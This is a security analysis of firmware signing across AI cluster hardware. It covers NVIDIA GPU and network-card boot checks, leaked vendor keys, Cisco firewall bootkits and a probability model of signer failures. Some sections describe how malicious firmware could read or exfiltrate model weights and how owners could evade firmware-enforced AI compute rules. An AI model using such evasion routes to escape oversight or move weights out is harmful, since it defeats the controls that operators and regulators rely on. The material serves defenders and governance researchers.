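The firmware on these processors is closed, and NVIDIA has not published the details of how they hand over to each other. Gu and colleagues could not establish which processor performs some of the most important security tasks. Speakers in a 2023 talk at GTC, NVIDIA's developer conference, said the FSP sets up confidential mode and produces attestations, but in NVIDIA's patents SEC2 does both. Gu and colleagues think NVIDIA moved these functions as the design evolved. NVIDIA's driver code suggests that in the next generation, Blackwell, SEC2 can also start the GSP, so the six steps may not describe a B200 exactly.

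The team also measured how much of the GPU a server's owner can see. They read the H100's entire 16-megabyte main block of control registers 4 bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads, or roughly 333,000, returned a value. In confidential mode, a firewall hides most registers, and only 1,042 reads returned anything other than zero or an error. NVIDIA hasn't documented what most of the remaining registers do, and Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain why those registers need to stay visible.

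None of this applies directly to other companies' accelerators. Gu and colleagues tested only the H100, and AMD's accelerators and Google's TPUs depend on their makers' own designs and keys. The EntrySign flaw was in AMD's main processors, so it isn't evidence about AMD's accelerators. Many TPU customers rent the chips through Google's cloud, so they have to trust Google as both chip maker and server operator.

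### Modified firmware on consumer cards

People have bypassed some of NVIDIA's firmware checks on gaming graphics cards. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken* (2023) reports that two forum members independently released altered versions of NVIDIA's firmware installer. Gamers wanted them because modified firmware can raise a card's voltage and power limits.

On GeForce cards up to the RTX 20 series (Turing), owners could install firmware that they had modified. On newer cards, including the RTX 4090, they could install another card's firmware, but only if it was unmodified and signed by NVIDIA. The signature check on these newer cards still worked, but the check on which card the firmware was for failed. ASUS DriverHub had a similar weakness because it accepted any program with an ASUS signature.

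This is also fairly good evidence that NVIDIA's firmware key for the newer cards wasn't circulating. Anyone with the key could have signed modified firmware, which plenty of gamers would have wanted, but the new programs still couldn't do this eighteen months after the theft. The thieves also said that their mining tool worked without new firmware on the card, which would be an odd way to build it if they could sign firmware. The evidence is weaker for data-centre GPUs, which may use other keys and have no comparable community of hobbyists. It also doesn't rule out a thief who kept a key secret.

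The bypass is unlikely to work on an H100. NVIDIA had already fixed the more serious half of the problem on its newer consumer cards, and the H100 adds the FSP's boot ROM and, on some boards, the external chip. Operators still running the T4, a Turing-generation data-centre card, have more reason to worry, although TechPowerUp reports results only for GeForce cards.

A flaw in the H100's boot ROM would be much harder to repair, and NVIDIA has shipped flawed boot ROMs before. Temkin's *Fusée Gelée* documents one in NVIDIA's Tegra processors for embedded devices. It let an attacker run their own code before any protections took effect, which undermined the whole root of trust. Red Hot Cyber describes another in the Tegra X2 from 2016, which NVIDIA can't fix with an update. The X2 attack requires physical contact with the device. Nobody has reported such a flaw in the FSP, but few people outside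 NVIDIA have been able to look for one.

### Flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA's recent security notices are mostly about the controllers around the GPU. Server makers often buy eight GPUs mounted on a single board, which NVIDIA calls HGX. The board has its own management controller. In March 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council warned about a flaw in the HGX version for Hopper GPUs such as the H100. Someone with administrator access to the server's BMC could gain administrator access to the HGX controller, then run code on it or tamper with data. The flaw has a severity score of 8.1 out of 10.

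The same kind of flaw appeared in the next generation. *CVE-2025-23337*, a copy of an NVIDIA bulletin, describes how a BMC administrator could gain further rights on the management controller of GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. These flaws matter more because attackers have many ways to take over a BMC. An intruder who exploited one of Supermicro's flaws on a GPU server might then have reached the GPU board, if the owner had not updated the board as well.

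Two other flaws are in the firmware on the GPU card. One, which the UAE Cyber Security Council also lists, let a customer with ordinary access to a rented GPU stop it from working by writing to a register that should have been off limits. The other, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), is a wrong setting that could let an attacker choose an unsafe level of debug access. Its score is 4.2 and NVIDIA lists only a loss of service as the result, but debug access often relaxes a chip's other protections. In May 2026, Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260507109* (2026) reported a related flaw in the B300 system's network chip, where debug modes could override locks.

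The flaws closest to a root of trust are in DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer. In November 2025 NVIDIA fixed a critical flaw that let a privileged user reach protected areas of the computer's main chip, according to the UAE Cyber Security Council. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) describes another flaw, in the system firmware, with a severity score of 8.2. Both could let an attacker run code. These flaws could matter even to an operator with no DGX Spark in its data centre, because a developer's desktop machine may hold passwords for a cluster.

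None of these notices describes a way to make a data-centre GPU accept firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed.

### What malicious GPU firmware could reach

Someone with NVIDIA's firmware key, or a way into its signing process, could produce malicious firmware that every check in the chain would accept. That firmware could read the model weights, which have to be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the model runs because a GPU can't calculate with encrypted data. Confidential computing doesn't prevent this, because it protects the data from the server's owner and treats NVIDIA's firmware as trustworthy. SEC2 even holds the keys that decrypt what the customer sends.

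Researchers have carried out an attack like this on Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. Hasan (2025), in *FAARM*, explains how the attack, called MOLE, works. The phone's operating system loads firmware into the GPU's microcontroller, and nothing checks its signature. An attacker who controls the operating system can load their own firmware, which then reads protected memory at more than 40 megabytes per second or changes the results of an AI model without any visible sign. At that speed, copying the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 would take

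$$\frac{80{,}000 \text{ MB}}{40 \text{ MB/s}} = 2{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 33 \text{ minutes}.$$

A data-centre GPU has much faster connections than a phone, so an attacker would probably be limited more by the need to avoid notice than by connection speed. The H100 verifies its firmware, so the attacker would first need a valid signature or a flaw in the check. Hasan's claim that the same weakness affects cloud accelerators is therefore too broad.

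Altered firmware can also attack the rest of the server, because GPUs read and write system memory directly. On an older NVIDIA GPU, academic researchers ran modified code on one of the small auxiliary processors and used it to read and write any part of the server's memory. A component called the IOMMU restricts which memory a device can reach, but the researchers found ways around it, even in the mode people had considered safest. A confidential virtual machine has better protection, because the main processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and gives the GPU access only to a shared area.

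The attacker would still have to get the weights out of the data center. Firmware on a GPU has to send data through the server or a network card, so a cluster that tightly limits outgoing traffic could stop or slow the theft. Large models are also split across many GPUs, each holding only part of the weights. That would hinder an attacker who had altered one card, but not one who got malicious firmware into an official driver, since operators usually install the same driver on every server. Attestation wouldn't reveal the malicious firmware in that case either, because NVIDIA also supplies the reference measurements.

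Sabotage would be easier than theft, since the firmware wouldn't have to send anything out. It could introduce small errors into a training run or change a deployed model's answers in particular cases.

### Rules enforced through GPU firmware

Some researchers want to use signed firmware to enforce rules about AI development. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that would stop an accelerator from running unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly authorised it. Authorisation could depend on auditors getting evidence that the owner had kept to an agreement, for example about how much computing power to use for training.

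The appeal of this approach is speed, because an update could bring the rule to chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that purpose-built hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older accelerators in leading AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work on it.

But the rule would depend on the same vendor keys as everything else in the GPU. NVIDIA, or another company whose firmware runs on the accelerator, would have to sign the firmware containing the rule. Anyone who stole the key could sign a version without the rule, and owners who wanted to escape the rule would have a reason to buy that version. An owner could also reinstall firmware from before the rule unless the chip refused older versions.

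Most safeguards against malicious firmware are designed for owners who want them to work. Under the rule, the owner may instead be trying to defeat them, with administrator rights, physical access and plenty of time. Most operators are unlikely to face an attacker who disturbs a chip's voltage during the signature check, but a government determined to break an agreement could set up a laboratory to do it. Petrie and Aarne accept that firmware isn't fully resistant to physical attacks. For stronger guarantees, they propose a separate processor in an enclosure that reveals tampering or disables the accelerator in response.

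Lite Hash Rate was a commercial rule of this kind. If the thieves' tool worked as they claimed, it let miners evade the rule without forging firmware. A firmware limit on AI training could fail in the same way if the software around it allowed users to bypass it.

An authorisation requirement would also let whoever issues the authorisations shut down a cluster, and an attacker who blocked or stole them could do the same. Petrie and Aarne's separate processor could require several parties to approve each change to its rules, so no single company or government could rewrite them. On today's GPUs, NVIDIA's signature alone is enough to approve a firmware change.

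## Firmware signing on switches, firewalls and network cards

Switches and network cards carry data between the GPUs in a cluster, and firewalls sit between the cluster and the internet. These network devices run their own signed firmware, and an attacker who alters it may be able to read or redirect data without tampering with a GPU. A spying group has altered the firmware on Cisco firewalls. Two flaws in Cisco products could also have let an attacker load unsigned software on a switch or change the hardware that checks a device's software. None of these attacks requires a leaked signing key.

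### What each device could expose

| Equipment | What it does | What an attacker who controls it could do |
|---|---|---|
| NVSwitch chips and switch trays | Carry data between GPUs in a server or rack | Read or change that data |
| Network cards, such as NVIDIA's ConnectX and BlueField | Connect a server to the cluster and to storage | See what the server sends and receives, and possibly read its memory |
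| Cluster switches | Connect the servers to each other | Copy, block or redirect traffic from many servers |
| Storage switches | Connect servers to shared drives | Copy model weights and training data as servers load them |
| Firewalls | Filter traffic at the edge and often handle remote logins | Steal passwords, let outsiders in and let stolen data out |

Encryption prevents much of the reading and copying, but not the blocking. Without it, a compromised device would see a great deal very quickly. NVIDIA lists 400 gigabits per second as the top speed of a ConnectX-7 card, or 50 gigabytes per second, so a terabyte of model weights could pass through one card in

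$$\frac{1{,}000 \text{ GB}}{50 \text{ GB/s}} = 20 \text{ s}.$$

An attacker who also controls the firewall could lift any limits on outgoing traffic that would slow the theft.

### The 2024 flaw in Cisco's switches

Cisco's data-centre switches run the NX-OS operating system. On models with Secure Boot, the boot loader should verify Cisco's signature on NX-OS before running it. Cisco's Secure Boot is a hardware-based mechanism separate from UEFI Secure Boot. In December 2024 Cisco disclosed CVE-2024-20397, a flaw in the boot loader's settings that let an attacker use boot loader commands to skip the signature check and load any software.

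The attack required either physical access to the switch, without a password, or an administrator's login. Cisco based its severity rating on physical access, and the published inputs give a score of 5.2 out of 10. The login route probably matters more in a guarded data centre, because altered software could keep an intruder in control after the administrator changes a stolen password. Cisco knew of no malicious use.

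SecurityWeek's *Bootloader Vulnerability Impacts Over 100 Cisco Switches* lists affected products including Nexus 3000, 7000 and 9000 switches, MDS 9000 storage switches, and the UCS 6400 and 6500 units that connect groups of Cisco servers to a network. An AI cluster could easily contain some of these. The Nexus 9364D-GX2A, for example, has 64 ports that run at 400 gigabits per second, the same speed as a ConnectX-7 card.

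Cisco fixed the flaw in the BIOS, the switch's start-up firmware. Some ways of installing a fixed version of NX-OS leave the old BIOS in place, so Cisco recommends checking the BIOS version afterwards. Each switch also has a spare BIOS in case the main one becomes corrupted, and on some models administrators have to update the spare separately. Cisco added information about this to its advisory only in February 2025, so operators who updated promptly in December may have left a vulnerable copy in place. One model, the Nexus 92160YC-X, will not get a fix because Cisco no longer provides security support for it.

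The same check had failed before. Cisco (2017) disclosed a flaw that let an administrator load an unsigned image. The company announced another signature flaw in March 2019, and two months later Cisco (2019) described several more, this time in the commands for installing software. On a switch with the March fix, an attacker could use the later flaws to install an unsigned image but apparently could not start it. Cisco has needed four rounds of fixes in seven years, which is a good reason not to rely on this check alone.

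### RayInitiator, a bootkit on firewalls without Secure Boot

In May 2025, government agencies asked Cisco to help investigate attacks on its ASA 5500-X firewalls. Cisco (2025) found that the attackers had combined previously unknown flaws to take full control of firewalls over the internet, without a password. Firewalls were vulnerable if their VPN web services, which let staff connect from outside, were switched on. Cisco linked the attacks with high confidence to the group behind ArcaneDoor, an earlier campaign against its firewalls. CISA called the new campaign "widespread" in an emergency directive to US federal agencies.

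On some firewalls, the attackers then altered the start-up firmware to keep control after restarts and software upgrades. *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), a report from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes how they wrote a bootkit called RayInitiator into the boot loader. At each start, the altered boot loader changed the next program in memory, that program changed the Linux kernel, and the kernel changed the main firewall program.

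The main firewall program then waited for a VPN login request containing codes unique to that victim. The request carried a second piece of malware, LINE VIPER, partly disguised as a certificate. LINE VIPER ran in memory and could:

- record the commands that administrators typed
- capture network traffic without the capture appearing in the firewall's own list
- let the attackers' devices through the VPN without logging in
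- suppress chosen log messages

NCSC observed it capturing traffic from three network login protocols, which could have helped the attackers move from the firewall to other systems.

Cisco's signature on its updates couldn't prevent any of this, because these models didn't verify the first software to run. The firewalls date from 2012, before Cisco developed Secure Boot for the range. Keeping them up to date wasn't enough either, since the firmware versions that NCSC examined were fully patched at the time of the investigation.

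Cisco confirmed compromises on six models: the 5512-X, 5515-X, 5525-X, 5545-X, 5555-X and 5585-X. Support for three had already ended, and it ended for the others on 30 September 2025, five days after Cisco published its findings. The lack of Secure Boot let the attackers stay on the devices, but Cisco decided not to assign it a CVE number. Operators who look for weak equipment by searching for CVE numbers will therefore find only the flaws that the attackers used to get in.

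Owners could remove RayInitiator by installing a fixed release. When the firewall starts with that release, it checks its start-up firmware, deletes any bootkit it finds and writes a log file. Cisco's list of models that do this omits the 5585-X, and Cisco doesn't explain why. Cisco also told owners of compromised firewalls to replace every password, certificate and key stored on them, and recommended new hardware for models that can't be upgraded.

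### The same group on firewalls with Secure Boot

In 2025 Cisco had seen no successful attacks on models with Secure Boot. But on 23 April 2026, CISA (2026) and NCSC published a report on FIRESTARTER, a backdoor for Cisco's newer Firepower and Secure Firewall devices. According to CyberScoop, CISA found it on a US federal agency's firewall after network monitoring revealed suspicious connections. Cisco's researchers attributed it to the ArcaneDoor group.

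Cisco lists seven affected product series, including the Firepower 4100 and the Secure Firewall 4200. As far as Cisco knows, the attackers broke in through the 2025 flaws before owners installed the September fixes. The backdoor survived the upgrade, so an owner who followed Cisco's instructions could still have had an intruder seven months later.

The FIRESTARTER malware survives the firewall's restart and shutdown commands, but pulling out the power cord removes it. This suggests that it saves itself during an orderly shutdown and doesn't alter the firmware that Secure Boot checks. If so, the attackers avoided Secure Boot rather than broke it, by staying in the operating system, where a check at start-up may not cover every file.

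Cisco advises owners to erase the whole device and install a newer release rather than cut the power, which can corrupt the disk. The backdoor is harder to find than to remove. Cisco Talos, the company's threat research group, published file names to search for but called them "somewhat brittle" indicators, and Cisco warns that the attackers could rename the malicious process.

### Thrangrycat, a flaw in the hardware behind Secure Boot

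Cisco (2019) disclosed a flaw in Secure Boot on its devices. Part of Secure Boot ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be changed by loading a new configuration. The code for updating this chip did not properly check who was making the change, so an attacker could write an altered configuration to it and interfere with the verification of everything that started afterwards. Researchers at Red Balloon Security found the flaw, CVE-2019-1649, and named it Thrangrycat.

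CERT/CC's *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code* (2019) warned that Thrangrycat let an attacker make lasting changes to a device's root of trust. SC Media's *‘Thrangrycat’ flaw in millions of Cisco devices could enable ‘Secure Boot’ bypass* adds that attackers might be able to block later updates to the chip, which would prevent the owner from repairing it.

According to Tenable's *Thrangrycat*, Cisco disputed that the flaw affected its Trust Anchor module, the hardware that Secure Boot depends on. The dispute makes little practical difference, because Cisco accepts in its advisory that an attacker could tamper with Secure Boot's verification and, in some circumstances, start malicious software.

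To exploit Thrangrycat, an attacker needed administrator rights and access to the operating system underneath Cisco's command line. They also needed an attack written for that particular hardware, because an attack for one platform probably wouldn't work on another. Red Balloon showed that an attacker could get the necessary access remotely by combining Thrangrycat with a second flaw, in the web interface of Cisco's IOS XE operating system. Exploiting that flaw also required a login. Cisco knew of demonstration code for one router, the ASR 1001-X, but didn't know of any real attacks.

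Thrangrycat affected routers, firewalls and switches, including many Nexus 3000 and 9000 models. The Nexus 9364C also needed a fix for the 2024 flaw. In 2025 Cisco described the ASA 5506-X, 5508-X and 5516-X firewalls as protected by Secure Boot, but all three had been vulnerable to Thrangrycat. Secure Boot is dependable on them only if the owner installed the 2019 fix.

For most products, the fix required reprogramming the chip on the owner's premises. If this failed, the device could stop working and need new hardware. Cisco released some fixes immediately and scheduled others for as late as January 2020. An operator with hundreds of switches would have had to weigh the risk of leaving a flaw that nobody was known to have exploited against the risk of breaking some switches during the repair.

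### How ConnectX and BlueField cards check firmware

Older NVIDIA network cards let an update tool on the server write directly to their flash memory, so the card itself had no say in what the tool installed. NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update* describes the replacement, available from the ConnectX-4 onwards. The card's running firmware blocks direct writing and accepts a new image only if it passes four checks:

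1. A key that the running firmware recognises must verify the image's signature.
2. The image must be for the same model of card.
3. The new firmware must also have these protections, so an attacker can't use an update to remove them.
4. The version must not be on a list of forbidden versions.

The second check addresses the weakness that let gamers install another card's firmware on NVIDIA's graphics cards. But the protections depend on the network card's security setting. Some network cards still permit the older method, which doesn't require a signed image, so an operator has to confirm the setting on each card, not just the model name.

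These checks apply when someone installs firmware. An attacker who rewrites the flash chip by other means would avoid them unless the card also verifies its firmware at every start. NVIDIA lists the ConnectX-7 board for its GB200 racks as "Secure Boot Enabled".

NVIDIA's BlueField cards have their own processors and run Linux. Their boot chain starts from a key hash stored in permanent fuses, and NVIDIA enables UEFI Secure Boot by default for the later stages. NVIDIA lists dependence on Microsoft or itself as signer among the disadvantages of this default. Operators can use their own keys instead, but they are then responsible for protecting them.

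Even a simpler ConnectX card has more than one signer. It contains a small start-up program that the server's UEFI firmware loads, for example to start the server over the network. This program needs a signature under a Microsoft certificate. NVIDIA's *Customer Affecting Changes* (2025) announced that all ConnectX-6 Dx releases from February 2026 would use Microsoft's 2023 certificate authority instead of the 2011 one. If a server lacks the newer certificate, a correct card update could leave it unable to start over the network.

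### Rollback and revocation on network cards

NVIDIA's documented protection against rollback is a forbidden list, which has room for 32 individual firmware versions and a minimum version number. The minimum in NVIDIA's example is zero, which excludes no versions, but its real firmware may use a different minimum.

The list is part of the firmware image, so a card can start blocking a version only when it receives newer firmware. Even on an updated card, an attacker might be able to install a slightly older version that is still allowed and has a shorter list, then install a version that the newer list forbids. The card could prevent this by keeping the newest list it has received. The list includes a creation date that would make this possible, but NVIDIA doesn't explain whether cards use it that way.

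NVIDIA documents less about revoking a leaked key. Each firmware image contains eight public keys, and whoever builds the image can change them. If a key leaked, NVIDIA could presumably release firmware without it, but cards that had not installed that firmware would still accept the leaked key. Before a card was updated, an attacker with the key might also install firmware on it that rejects NVIDIA's updates. NVIDIA's update instructions give no procedure for this. On a BlueField card, a leak of the key that matches the fuses could be as hard to repair as the leak of MSI's Boot Guard keys.

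The same instructions explain how customers can replace the keys in an image and sign it themselves. Customers have to set the keys and the forbidden list before signing, presumably so that the signature covers both. The instructions don't explain how a card that recognises only NVIDIA's keys would accept the first image signed by a customer.

Recent cards can also report what they are running. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists attestation for the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3, and for the chip in its newest GPU switches. NVIDIA publishes reference measurements for the first code that the ConnectX-7 loads. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Measurements* shows that the card also measures its security settings, such as its fuses, but the reference file omits that value. An operator could still compare the value across a few hundred identical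 cards and investigate any that differ.

### Leaked keys for network equipment

None of the Cisco advisories or government reports on these attacks mentions a leaked firmware signing key. Lapsus$ published certificates from NVIDIA, which makes ConnectX and BlueField network cards, but those certificates were for Windows software.

The ArcaneDoor group's behaviour is modest evidence that it did not have Cisco's signing key. With the key, it could have signed altered start-up firmware for the newer firewalls in 2025. The group's bootkit was confirmed only on models that did not check signatures, and on newer firewalls the group later used a backdoor that disappears when the device loses power. But a group with the key might save it for a more important target, since using it would risk revealing the theft.

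The lack of reports about other thieves is weaker evidence. The public learned about MSI's keys because a gang published them, and a spy agency would have no reason to publish keys it stole. Researchers also find leaks by searching large collections of firmware, as Binarly did for PCs and servers. Cisco lets customers download only software they have a licence for, so outsiders probably have fewer switch images to search.

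## What the cases share and where they differ

Attackers used four of the fourteen failures in the table below against real victims. Nobody has publicly reported an attack that used any of the other ten, although some of the leaked keys have been available to anyone since 2022.

| Case | What the attacker held or used | Check that passed | Access still needed | Who found it, and how long it took | Could trust be withdrawn? | Known attacks |
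|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASUS Live Update (ShadowHammer) | Use of two ASUS certificates and ASUS's update servers | Windows' signature check | None on customers' computers | Kaspersky, 7 months after the attack began | Yes, at the risk of blocking genuine programs | Yes |
| NVIDIA certificates | Two stolen certificates with private keys | Windows' driver check | Administrator rights | The thieves published them; researchers found signed malware within days | Partly, until Microsoft changed its rules in 2026 | Yes |
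| Baton Drop (BlackLotus, BlackX) | Old Windows boot program signed by Microsoft | Secure Boot | Administrator rights or physical access | Criminals advertised a bootkit within a year of the fix | Yes, by hand | Yes |
| Cisco ASA firewalls (RayInitiator) | Unknown flaws in the VPN web services | None, as these models lacked Secure Boot | A network connection to the firewall | Government agencies; start date unclear | No signature to revoke; a fixed release removes the bootkit | Yes |
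| Gigabyte updater | Missing and faulty checks | None worked properly | A position on the network path | Eclypsium; age of the flaw unclear | Yes, with new firmware | None |
| LC/FC keys | Published Boot Guard keys | Boot Guard | A way to write to the flash chip | Binarly, about a month after publication | Not for root keys | None |
| MSI keys | Stolen Boot Guard and image-signing keys | Boot Guard, update check | A way to write to the flash chip | Binarly, about two months after the theft | Not for root keys | None |
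| Clevo keys | Boot Guard keys in an update package | Boot Guard | A way to write to the flash chip | Thierry Laurion; date of the leak unclear | Not for the root key | None |
| PKfail | Leaked test platform key | Secure Boot | Administrator rights | Binarly, 12 years after the oldest affected firmware | Yes, machine by machine | None |
| EntrySign | Published example key, unsuitable function | AMD's microcode check | Administrator rights on the host | Google, about 7 years after the first affected chips | Yes, with new UEFI firmware | None |
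| Eleven old shims | Flawed boot loaders signed by Microsoft | Secure Boot | Administrator rights or physical access | ESET, about 10 years after the fix for one flaw | Yes, with a new forbidden list | None |
| EDK II network boot | Overflow flaw in shared code | None, as the attack comes before the check | Access to the network during start-up | Google, then Anthropic, after 18 years | Only model by model | None |
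| Supermicro BMC images | A genuine signature on an altered file | The BMC's update check | Administrator rights on the BMC or server | NVIDIA and Binarly; age of the flaw unclear | Partly, as the signing keys stayed the same | None |
| Thrangrycat | Rewritable chip behind Cisco's Secure Boot | Cisco's Secure Boot | Administrator rights | Red Balloon; age of the flaw unclear | Yes, by reprogramming each device | None |

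In ten of the cases, an attacker needs high privileges on the machine, physical access or a way to write to its flash chip. Attackers are known to have exploited two of those ten. They also exploited the ASUS and Cisco cases, which are two of the four that need no such access. The numbers are too small to prove much, but they suggest that operators should first fix flaws that need no such access.

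### Who noticed

Outsiders discovered or exposed almost all of these failures. Most of these outsiders were security companies or researchers at other technology firms, but in two cases thieves published what they had stolen. Outsiders sometimes also had to press for publicity. Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky, quoted by Computerworld, told ASUS that his company would block ASUS's certificate and that people would see the alerts, so ASUS couldn't keep the attack quiet.

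The table probably exaggerates this pattern. A company that finds its own flaw can fix it quietly, whereas security companies have a commercial reason to publish. Binarly, which sells a firmware scanning product, was involved in five of the fourteen cases.

Keys that someone had put online were discovered fairly quickly. Mistakes in design or in old code took much longer to find, from about seven years for EntrySign to 18 years for the EDK II flaw.

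### Shared keys and shared code

Several failures spread because companies had copied a key from the same source. Matrosov and Pagani describe five of the untrusted platform keys behind PKfail. Each was in products from at least four makers, including Dell, Gigabyte and Supermicro. An operator who split an order between those three companies to spread the risk could still have received the same key in every machine.

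Another of the five keys was in 483 products, about a third more than the leaked key, so the careless upload could have done more damage if it had contained that key instead.

The original project may fix a flaw in shared code while other companies keep using old copies. The main shim project fixed one of the flaws in the eleven old boot loaders about ten years before ESET reported them, and the flaw had no CVE number until that report.

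A single forgotten shim can also make a machine trust many other old programs. ESET found that the number ranged from fewer than ten for specialised tools to almost a hundred for well-known Linux distributions.

### How long it took to withdraw trust

Microsoft fixed Baton Drop in January 2022, but fourteen months later ESET (2023) found that the vulnerable files were still not on the forbidden list. Secure Boot still accepted them in June 2023, according to NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide*, and the BlackX attackers were relying on them in 2026.

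ASUS announced a certificate revocation in April 2019, about two and a half months after Kaspersky first met the company and three weeks after the attack became public. TechPowerUp's *ASUS Updates Security Certificates of Motherboards, Graphics Cards, Mini PCs, Workstations* (2019) reproduces the notice, which warned that Windows might block genuine ASUS programs or refuse to uninstall some of them. ASUS told affected owners to turn off User Account Control, which asks for permission before a program makes major changes, and to restore it afterwards. The notice presented the change as an upgrade and did not mention the attack, but the timing suggests that ASUS was revoking the compromised certificates.

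Revocation is sometimes ready before a flaw is disclosed. ESET and its partners published the details of the eleven shims only once Microsoft had the new forbidden list ready. In an earlier case, ESET reported another flawed boot program in June 2024, and Security Affairs reports that Microsoft revoked the affected files in January 2025. Seven months is slow, but attackers gain less from a delay while the flaw is still secret.

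Even after Microsoft publishes a revocation, some machines may not receive it. In July 2024, Microsoft blocked several boot programs with known flaws, but the UEFI Forum, the industry body behind the UEFI standard, left some of them off its copy of the forbidden list. According to Matrosov and Pagani, that copy stayed incomplete for about six months, and devices that got their updates from sources other than Microsoft, such as the Linux Vendor Firmware Service, remained exposed. The gap could therefore have affected AI clusters that use this service.

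Large revocations also use up the forbidden list's limited space. One set of revocations in 2020, for a GRUB 2 flaw called BootHole, took up 10 of the 32 kilobytes that machines typically reserve for the list.

Some vendors respond by removing a bad file from their downloads, which does not revoke it. Gigabyte took this approach with a signed firmware update tool that attackers could use to bypass Secure Boot, promising in a statement reproduced by Sarvepalli (2026) to remove the tool from its update packages. Existing copies still work, so Sarvepalli tells administrators to make sure their forbidden lists block the vulnerable files.

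### Keystone and the cost of replacing hardware

Keystone makes hardware wallets, small devices that hold the private keys to their owners' cryptocurrency. In October 2026 an intruder exploited a flaw in a monitoring tool on the company's website and obtained the key that its wallets use to prove they are genuine, according to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026). Keystone couldn't replace the key in finished devices and decided to destroy 18,835 unsold ones that contained it.

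To check that a wallet is genuine, its owner scans a QR code from Keystone's website. The wallet uses its stored key to decrypt the short code in the QR code, and the owner enters the result on the website. Anyone with the stolen key could build a counterfeit that passes this check. The factory writes the key into memory that can be written only once, and the firmware refuses a second key, so Keystone couldn't replace the key in the devices in its warehouse.

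The stolen key doesn't sign firmware, so the thief can't use it to alter a wallet that somebody already owns. Keystone has reported no counterfeits or thefts of cryptocurrency. A leaked Boot Guard root key gives an attacker more power over existing machines, but the key's owner has the same difficulty replacing it.

Destroying the unsold stock also doesn't protect customers who already have wallets. Keystone told anyone who received a wallet with the old key after 20 October that it could be counterfeit even if it passed the check. The company considers wallets delivered before that date safe if they pass. That assurance is weak because 20 October is the day Keystone noticed the intruder, and it hasn't said when the intruder first got in.

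The same remedy, scrapping the devices, would be far more expensive for AI hardware. If an accelerator cost $30,000 (an invented round figure), scrapping 18,835 of them would cost about $565 million. An operator would probably keep using the hardware and try to stop attackers from loading firmware onto it, much as owners of the affected MSI boards must.

### Why so few attacks are on record

Private keys became public in five of the fourteen cases, but attackers are known to have used only NVIDIA's. The first Boot Guard keys leaked in October 2022, and four years later there is no known victim of an attack that used any of the leaked firmware keys.

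The leaked keys could be less dangerous than they sound, since an attacker still has to write working firmware for a particular model and get it onto the flash chip, though some groups have managed this. By January 2022, researchers knew of three cases of attackers using malicious UEFI firmware. Kaspersky found the second in a campaign against diplomats and members of a non-governmental organisation, and the third, MoonBounce, on a motherboard's flash chip (Kaspersky, 2022). All three came to light before the Boot Guard leaks, so these groups can't have relied on the keys that became public later.

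Only three cases are known, but others may have gone unnoticed because hardly anyone was looking. Kaspersky says firmware malware has "limited visibility to security products", and MoonBounce first appeared in spring 2021, months before the company announced it. Misuse of NVIDIA's certificates was easier to spot because it involved Windows files, which antivirus products routinely scan, whereas few owners ever inspect a flash chip.

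Attackers may also have had easier options. Microsoft stressed in its guidance on BlackLotus that a bootkit helps intruders stay on a machine and avoid detection, but doesn't give them access in the first place. An intruder who already has administrator rights can steal files or install ransomware without touching the firmware. For attackers who want a bootkit, Baton Drop is more convenient than a leaked Boot Guard key because one old Microsoft file works on computers from many makers, while each of MSI's keys works only on certain MSI models. The BlackX group chose Baton Drop in early 2026, when MSI's keys had been public for more than two and a half years.

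Easier options probably explain most of the lack of known attacks using the leaked keys, because they also explain what attackers did instead. A few attacks may have gone undetected, most likely by spy agencies against carefully chosen targets. There is little evidence that the leaked keys are safe. If attackers have ignored them because old boot files were easier to use, the keys will become more attractive as administrators finish revoking those files. A group that wanted to stay inside an AI cluster for months would also have more use for hidden firmware than an ordinary ransomware gang would.

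### An invented example with twelve signers

Suppose an AI cluster depends on firmware from 12 separate signers, each with a 2% chance per year of a serious failure, such as a stolen key or a broken signature check. Both numbers are invented. We can't estimate a real rate from the cases because they don't show how many companies had no failure.

If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one signer fails within a year is

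$$1 - 0.98^{12} \approx 21.5\%.$$

Over five years, there are 12 × 5 = 60 chances for something to go wrong, which gives

$$1 - 0.98^{60} \approx 70.2\%.$$

The result depends heavily on the 2% yearly chance per signer. At 0.5%, the five-year figure falls to 26%, and at 5% it rises to 95%. Even so, a risk that looks small for each company becomes substantial for a cluster that needs all of them to stay secure.

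Shared suppliers break the assumption of independence. Suppose the 12 signers form four groups of three, and the companies in each group share a supplier so closely that they always fail together. If each company's yearly risk is still 2%, the chance of any failure within five years drops to

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33.2\%.$$

That looks better, but every failure now affects three signers at once, and the average number of signers that fail each year has not changed.

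Sharing also makes the worst outcomes much more likely. If the 12 signers were independent, the chance that all of them would fail in the same year would be 0.02¹², or about 4 × 10⁻²¹. If all 12 used one supplier's code and failed whenever that code did, the chance would be 2%. Real clusters are somewhere in between. The EDK II flaw affected most of the industry's UEFI firmware, but drives and power supplies don't run that code.

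A failure at a signer is not yet a compromise of the cluster. Someone has to learn of the failure, choose this cluster, get the access listed in the table and prepare malicious firmware that works on its hardware. Suppose that each failure has a 5% chance of leading to a successful attack on this particular cluster, which is another invented figure. The yearly risk from each signer is then 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%, and the five-year risk from all 12, again assuming independence, is

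$$1 - 0.999^{60} \approx 5.8\%.$$

The 5% would have to be higher for some failures than for others. If a vendor can repair a flaw in a month, an attacker has little time to prepare. But if a root key leaks, an attacker who can't get into the cluster this year can try again later.

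## What an AI cluster operator can check beyond the vendor's signature

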